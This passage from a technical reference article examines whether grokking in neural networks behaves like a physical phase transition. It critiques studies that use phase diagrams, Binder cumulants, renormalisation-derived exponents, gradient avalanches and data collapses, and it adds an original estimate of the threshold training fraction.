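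In a follow-up, *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed grokking to weights that start out too large, and induced it on images, film reviews and molecules by enlarging the initial weights. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by holding the overall size of the weights fixed throughout training. Their networks grokked at every size they tried, but the delay grew exponentially with the size. When they divided the size by the one at which networks with the same p ordinarily grok, a single exponential rate described the delay for four values of p. This is closer to a data collapse than anything in the phase diagrams, although these values span only a factor of 1.7.

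A newer phase diagram has the same limitation as the originals. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) covers 384 combinations of settings on modular arithmetic. Nearly all runs generalised within 150,000 steps when weight decay was 1 or more, compared with fewer than 60 per cent at 0.1. Kataria calls this boundary sharp, but the study tested only four values of weight decay, each about three times the one before, so the data cannot show how sharp it is. The study also varied network width, but compared the resulting diagrams without rescaling them.

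### What "universality" means here

Liu and colleagues describe the similarity between their diagrams as universality. In physics, universality means that different systems share critical exponents and scaling functions, as when Biswas and Sen's model of opinion formation had the same exponents as the Ising magnet. In the grokking paper, it means that the same four phases recur in similar places when the task changes. This helps in choosing training settings, but it involves no exponents or predictions about what happens as p grows. The phases also shift somewhat on MNIST, and the grokking phase is missing from the paper's diagrams for the initial scale of the embeddings.

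A data collapse would need a curve, such as the RQI against f, measured at several values of p, and a rule for rescaling f. The phase diagrams have no such curves, but the theory of parallelograms supplies a rule.

### A size test for the theory

The following calculation is original to this reference. Suppose k training pairs have the same sum. Their summed embeddings must be equal, which takes k − 1 equations. The total number of equations is therefore the number of training pairs minus the number of distinct sums among them. Fixing the line takes p − 2 independent equations, since there are p embeddings and the position and scale remain free.

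For p = 10 and f = 0.4, there are 22 training pairs. On average they cover about 13.7 of the 19 possible sums, which leaves about 8.3 equations, and 8 are needed. So this simple count puts the threshold almost exactly where Liu and colleagues found it. For larger p the threshold falls quickly:

| p | f at which the equations suffice | f × p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.043 | 4.3 |
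| very large | 4.4/p | 4.4 |

The reason is that the number of pairs grows as p², while the number of embeddings to fix grows only as p. The natural rescaled variable is therefore x = fp. For large p, there are about xp/2 training pairs and 2p possible sums, of which the training data miss about 4p(1 − e^(−x/2))/x. This gives

equations/p ≈ x/2 − 2 + 4(1 − e^(−x/2))/x.

The right-hand side is a scaling function with no exponent to fit. It reaches 1, the number needed, at x ≈ 4.4. To test the theory, one could train the toy model at p = 10, 30 and 100 and plot the RQI against fp. The curves should roughly coincide. At p = 100, the count predicts a threshold of f = 0.043. If the threshold instead stayed near 0.4, the theory would fail to explain how much data a network needs.

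Passing the count is necessary but not sufficient, because some equations may follow from others. A symbol might also be missing from the training data, which leaves its position undetermined. Each symbol occurs in p pairs, so the chance of this is about e^(−fp), and the expected number of missing symbols is p e^(−fp). At the threshold in the table, this number is about 1 for p = 100 and 12 for p = 1,000. Keeping it below 1 requires fp to exceed ln p, so the threshold for a complete line eventually falls as (ln p)/p, and the curves drift slowly apart when plotted against fp. This drift may be hard to see with a criterion such as an RQI of 0.95, because a few misplaced symbols out of a thousand would barely change the RQI.

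A complete line of embeddings does not guarantee high accuracy, because the decoder cannot know the answer for a sum that never occurred in training. At p = 10 and f = 0.4, about 11 of the 33 held-out pairs have such sums. The threshold of 0.4 is therefore the threshold for learning the representation, and reaching 90 per cent accuracy takes more data.

The count also casts doubt on one piece of evidence for the theory. Liu and colleagues say that their threshold agrees with the findings of Power and colleagues, who used p = 97. For ordinary addition at that size, the count gives a threshold of about 0.045, so a threshold near 0.4 would be evidence against the theory. But Power and colleagues used modular tasks, and the equations do not carry over directly. If E_i + E_j depended only on the remainder of i + j after division by p, each embedding would differ from the next by the same step,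 and p steps would lead back to the start. The step would then have to be zero, making all the embeddings identical. In real networks the embeddings are instead arranged in a circle, and the decoder has to do more of the computation.

Independent work also supports a threshold that falls with p in modular addition. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analysed two-layer networks and proved that a number of training pairs proportional to p log p is enough to keep the generalising features stable. As a fraction of all p² pairs, this scales as (log p)/p, the same form as the missing-symbol estimate. The thresholds Tian measured in trained networks followed this curve closely. Gromov also found that the critical fraction decreases with p. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 paper on how transformers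 learn modular addition, reports that networks that grokked at p = 113 generalised immediately at p = 401 with the other settings unchanged, as expected if the same f is much further above the threshold at the larger p.

Some networks should behave differently. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that learners in the kernel regime, where a network's internal features hardly change during training, need a constant fraction of the pairs however large p is. A threshold that doesn't depend on p is therefore possible in principle, and *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* reports one in transformers, at values of f close to the 0.4 that Liu and colleagues found for p = 10. The equation count implies that this similarity is a coincidence.

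## Does grokking pass the finite-size tests for a phase transition?

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) uses mean-field theory to argue that grokking is a first-order transition, in which some neurons abruptly start to represent the target function, like droplets forming in a vapour. The theory applies to very large networks trained to equilibrium, and the control parameter is the amount of data, the noise or the network's width.

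Experiments published in 2026 tested networks of ordinary size for a phase transition. Grokking passed some finite-size tests, but an attempt to collapse the curves around a critical training fraction failed, and the successful collapses tested something narrower.

### The modulus as system size

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* treats the modulus p as the system size and the training fraction f as the control parameter. The researchers chose p because increasing it enlarges the task while leaving the network unchanged. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo p for 13 primes and ten values of f from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 random seeds for each combination. They then ran a second sweep near the suspected threshold, with six primes and 11 values of f from 0.36 to 0.46.

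Their order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal representation is. They feed a trained network examples that it has not seen, record the activity just before the output, and find the directions in which that activity varies most. The order parameter is

m = ln(variance along the five leading directions / variance along all the others).

If five directions hold 90 per cent of the variance, m is ln 9, or about 2.2. m should rise when a network replaces a diffuse, memorised representation with a compact one. Counting three directions instead of five gave the same conclusions, but counting ten weakened the contrast.

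As p grew, m rose more steeply with f. The researchers then used the 50 runs at each setting to compute a Binder cumulant (without the factor of 3/2) and the variance of m across runs, which serves as the susceptibility.

| | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| f at which the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
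| ΔAIC in favour of a transition over a crossover | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The crossings are weaker evidence here than in a magnet. A magnet's Binder cumulant tends to a different known value on each side of the transition, so the curves for different sizes have to cross. Here, the average of m is generally not zero in either phase, and wherever the 50 runs agree closely the cumulant is near 2/3, whichever phase they are in. The researchers accept that the magnet's values do not apply to m, but they still count a shared crossing as evidence of a transition. The curves also cross in more than one place, and the researchers kept only the main group of crossings. A rougher analysis of the first sweep put the threshold at 0.411. The spread in the second sweep is small partly because that sweep covered a window only 0.10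 wide. Crossings scattered at random across that window would have a standard deviation of about 0.029.

The case against a crossover rests on the peak of the variance, which should level off as p grows if the change is smooth. The researchers fitted the peak heights with a power law, A p^k, and with a curve that levels off, B(1 − e^(−bp)). They compared the two using AIC, which weighs quality of fit against the number of constants. Both formulas have two constants, so the comparison depends only on quality of fit. With one peak for each prime, a ΔAIC of 11.4 means that the levelling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times that of the power law, and a ΔAIC of 16.8 means about 16 times.

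This preference is clear, but the levelling curve is a weak alternative. It can never rise faster than in proportion to p, so it will fit worse whenever the peak grows faster than that over the range tested, even if the peak would level off at larger p. The researchers call it a simple null model and do not claim to have excluded every kind of crossover. The variance might also grow partly because typical values of m get larger with p, since m is the logarithm of a ratio and not an average confined between fixed limits.

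Whether the transition is continuous or first-order remains unresolved. The minimum of the Binder cumulant became negative at the two largest primes, and a negative minimum at large sizes usually indicates a first-order transition. But a first-order transition should also split the runs near the threshold into two groups, one with low m and one with high m, and the researchers found only one peak in the distribution of m. A few runs with extreme values can make the cumulant negative without such a split.

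### The collapse that failed

The researchers also tried to collapse the curves from the first sweep with the standard finite-size form, m = p^(−β/ν) F[(f − fc) p^(1/ν)]. With ν as the only free exponent, χ² per degree of freedom was below 0.01, whereas a sound fit gives a value near 1. A value this low means that the points typically lie within a tenth of an error bar of the curve, so the error bars are too wide, or the fit too flexible, for the collapse to test anything.

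Other estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on the pair of primes used. Between p = 53 and p = 251, the transition becomes 2.2 times narrower if 1/ν is 0.5 and 106 times narrower if it is 3.0. The data therefore barely constrain how fast the transition sharpens.

The researchers treat this as a failure and leave the exponents out of their main claims. They list four results that would have counted against a transition, none of which occurred: curves that did not sharpen with p, crossings that drifted steadily, a variance peak that levelled off, and crossings that dispersed in the second sweep. They do not list a failed collapse, although collapse is a much stricter test than any of the four.

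### A threshold that does not fall with p

The position of the threshold is also puzzling, because the theory of Liu and colleagues implies that it falls roughly as 1/p. As the prime p increases from 53 to 397, the threshold calculated by counting equations falls from about 0.08 to 0.01, but the transformers' threshold stayed near 0.4 with no significant drift.

The count applies to a toy model of ordinary addition, whereas the transformers learned modular addition with 128-dimensional embeddings and several more layers. But the difference in task alone cannot explain the gap, because the thresholds that Tian and Gromov found for modular addition in two-layer networks fall with p. Tian's (log p)/p threshold would fall by a factor of five over this range of primes.

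The limit on training time may have kept the threshold high. Every run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples each. At f = 0.4, that is about 18,000 passes through the training set for p = 53, but only about 325 for p = 397. Networks with large p might have generalised at smaller f with more training. The researchers also warn that, because the network's width is fixed, its capacity could become the bottleneck at larger p. Repeating the sweep with a step limit that grows with the training set would show whether the threshold of 0.4 comes from the task or the training budget.

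All 50 runs at a given p and f used the same training set, so the error bars don't include variation from the choice of training examples.

### Sharpening during training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, used training time instead of f as the control variable. They asked whether the jump in test accuracy during a run becomes sharper as p grows. Their network is the two-layer design that Gromov used, with 500 hidden neurons. They trained it 350 times over seven moduli and plotted mean test accuracy against

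x = p^(1/ν) (e − e_p)/e_p,

where e is the epoch (the number of passes through the training data) and e_p is the average epoch at which runs with modulus p reach 50 per cent test accuracy. With ν = 1.444, the curves fell on top of one another.

This value came from a separate calculation on networks with p = 97, described below, and not from adjusting the curves. When they searched for the best collapse, they found ν = 1.50 for the accuracy curves and 1.39 for the times at which individual runs reached 50 per cent. The prediction could easily have been wrong, so this is better evidence than a collapse with a fitted exponent.

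However, the collapse tests only the widths of the transitions, because the curve for each modulus is centred on its own value, e_p. A magnet's curves have to collapse around one critical temperature shared by all sizes. Centring each curve separately also removes any shift in the transition with size, although a finite system's transition should shift in a way that theory can predict.

Some narrowing would be likely even without a critical point. If the moment of grokking depended on an average over many independent training examples, the relative spread in timing would shrink as 1/p, because the number of examples grows as p². The measured spread shrank more slowly, as p^(−0.71), but shrinkage alone is weak evidence for a phase transition.

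### Where the exponent comes from

Renormalising a magnet means grouping neighbouring spins into blocks, treating each block as one spin, and calculating how strongly the blocks interact. Near a critical point, each step multiplies a small departure from that point by a fixed factor. If blocks are b spins wide and the factor for a departure in temperature is b^y, then ν = 1/y.

Neurons have no positions, so Chen and colleagues had to construct them. They defined a neuron's "spin" as the squared size of its weights, and the coupling between two neurons as the second derivative of the training loss with respect to their spins. The coupling is large when two neurons respond to the same examples and affect the same outputs. They arranged the 500 neurons in a line with strongly coupled neurons close together, then merged adjacent pairs into 250 blocks.

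Chen and colleagues measured the average coupling between nearest neighbours and between next-nearest neighbours, before and after merging, at 13 epochs and five strengths of weight decay. They then fitted a linear map from the two averages before merging to those after. The map stretches departures by a factor of 1.616 in one direction and 1.571 in another. The base-2 logarithms of these factors are 0.692 and 0.652. Chen and colleagues matched the larger logarithm to training time, which gives ν = 1/0.692 = 1.444, and the smaller to weight decay.

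Several steps in this calculation are fragile:

- The line of neurons is barely a line. The closest 2.5 per cent of pairs are only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the farthest 2.5 per cent, yet one of the relations that Chen and colleagues use assumes short-range interactions.
- The fit gives most weight to points near the centre of the transition, so 5 of the 65 points carry about 97 per cent of the total weight. The map has six fitted numbers.
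- The measured points lie mostly along the weight-decay direction, so there is little variation from which to determine the stretching that sets ν.
- The line has 500 neurons whatever the modulus. Chen and colleagues have to assume that p acts as the system's length, and they state this as a hypothesis.

They also computed four other critical exponents and compared all five with direct measurements. Of these, α describes the variance of the loss, β the total squared size of the weights, γ the variance of that total, and δ the response to weight decay. Measured and computed values differ by 1 to 10 per cent, but the five agreements are not independent, because all five computed values come from 0.692 and 0.652. These two numbers are nearly equal because the diagonal entries of the fitted map almost cancel. The last column of the table, calculated for this comparison, shows the exponents when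 both numbers are replaced by 0.672.

| Exponent | Measured | Computed from 0.692 and 0.652 | Computed from 0.672 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.549 | 0.556 | 0.512 |
| β | 0.545 | 0.503 | 0.488 |
| γ | 0.480 | 0.438 | 0.512 |
| ν | 1.400 | 1.444 | 1.488 |
| δ | 2.001 | 1.870 | 2.049 |

One number therefore comes within 12 per cent of all five measurements, so the agreement is closer to one confirmation than to five.

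The measurements also have problems. Chen and colleagues place the transition at epoch 145 and fit α, β and γ over windows in which the distance from that epoch changes only about threefold. Many smooth curves look like power laws over a range that short. The window for β runs from epoch 180 to 256, but every run had reached 99 per cent test accuracy by epoch 182. The variance used to estimate γ should peak at the transition, but it peaked at epoch 118. In the measurements' favour, α + 2β + γ comes to 2.12, close to the value of 2 that theory requires.

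### Avalanches in the gradients

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, took the number of parameters N as the size and looked for critical behaviour in the gradients, which determine how each parameter changes during training. The method borrows from a model of earthquakes. Wang places the parameters on a random graph and lets the 10 per cent with the largest gradients "topple", each passing 30 per cent of its gradient to its neighbours. This can push the neighbours over the threshold too. The size of an avalanche is the total number of topplings, and the dimension D is the exponent in

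largest avalanche ∝ N^D.

Wang trained networks with 81 to 2,001 parameters on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Dividing avalanche sizes by N^D, with D = 1.00 ± 0.02 as the only exponent, brought the distributions for eight network sizes roughly onto one curve.

This collapse is weak evidence for a critical point. Every avalanche starts with a tenth of the parameters toppling, so its size should be roughly proportional to N anyway. When Wang replaced the gradients with random numbers, D was still 0.99.

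The stronger claim is that D rises during training, from 0.90 before the network learns the task to 1.20 afterwards. Before learning, the largest avalanche per parameter is about 27 per cent smaller in the biggest network than in the smallest, and after learning it is about 90 per cent larger. But the networks trained on all four possible XOR inputs, which left no separate test set, so the experiment shows a sudden improvement in learning but cannot show delayed generalisation. Wang acknowledges this, but considers it an advantage because it isolates the change in the gradients.

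*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) repeated the analysis on addition modulo 59, which does have a test set, using transformers with 6,635 to 115,003 parameters. The avalanche distributions again collapsed roughly, with an exponent of 1.02. However, D crossed 1 in the opposite direction, falling from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after it. The XOR paper had described this companion study's result as "identical".

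Wang now interprets the opposite directions as a sign that D = 1 attracts both systems. That makes the theory harder to refute, since a crossing in either direction would support it. It still predicts a crossing at grokking and none in networks that never grok. D did stay above 1 in runs that failed to generalise, but those runs covered every available network width while the successful ones covered six, so the two groups are not directly comparable. Wang also found no evident crossing in ordinary training time. The crossing appears only after each run is aligned to its own grokking time, which ranged from epoch 29 to epoch 3,000.

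### Collapses that fit more than one theory

Even a collapse centred on a shared critical point may not identify the kind of transition. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then switched off random neurons during testing. Networks trained on more images had a lower loss when few neurons were off but a higher loss when many were off, and the loss curves for training sets of 10,000 to 60,000 images cross in between.

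Pan and colleagues collapsed the curves in two ways, each with two fitted parameters. The first multiplies the distance from the crossing by n^(1/ν), where n is the number of training images, as for an ordinary critical point. The second multiplies it by (ln n)^(1/σ), as for a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, in which the correlation length grows exponentially instead of as a power law. When 10 per cent of neurons were also switched off during training, χ² per degree of freedom was 27.4 for the power-law collapse and 26.6 for the logarithmic one.

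Pan and colleagues prefer the logarithm and describe its collapse as better on average, but across the five training settings for which they report both values, the average is about 124 for the logarithm and 123 for the power. Both are far too high for a good fit. The two forms are hard to tell apart because the largest training set is only six times the size of the smallest. With the fitted values ν = 8.1 and σ = 0.8, each form stretches the axis by 25 per cent over that range.

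*Emergence via Phase Transitions* (Truong, 2026) overlays 89 accuracy curves from transformers learning addition modulo 23, 31 and 41. It scales each curve to run from 0 to 1, centres it on its own grokking time, and divides time by 500 steps for all of them. The curves roughly follow ½(1 + tanh x), with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.93 for individual runs but 0.79 for the overlay. Truong concludes that grokking belongs to the universality class of Landau–Ginzburg theory, a standard description of phase transitions in which tanh gives the shape of a boundary between two phases.

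This rescaling does not depend on p, so it tests no exponent, and each of the 89 curves has its own centre. The tanh shape is not distinctive either, because the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, which has nothing to do with phase transitions, can be scaled to stay within about 0.01 of it everywhere.
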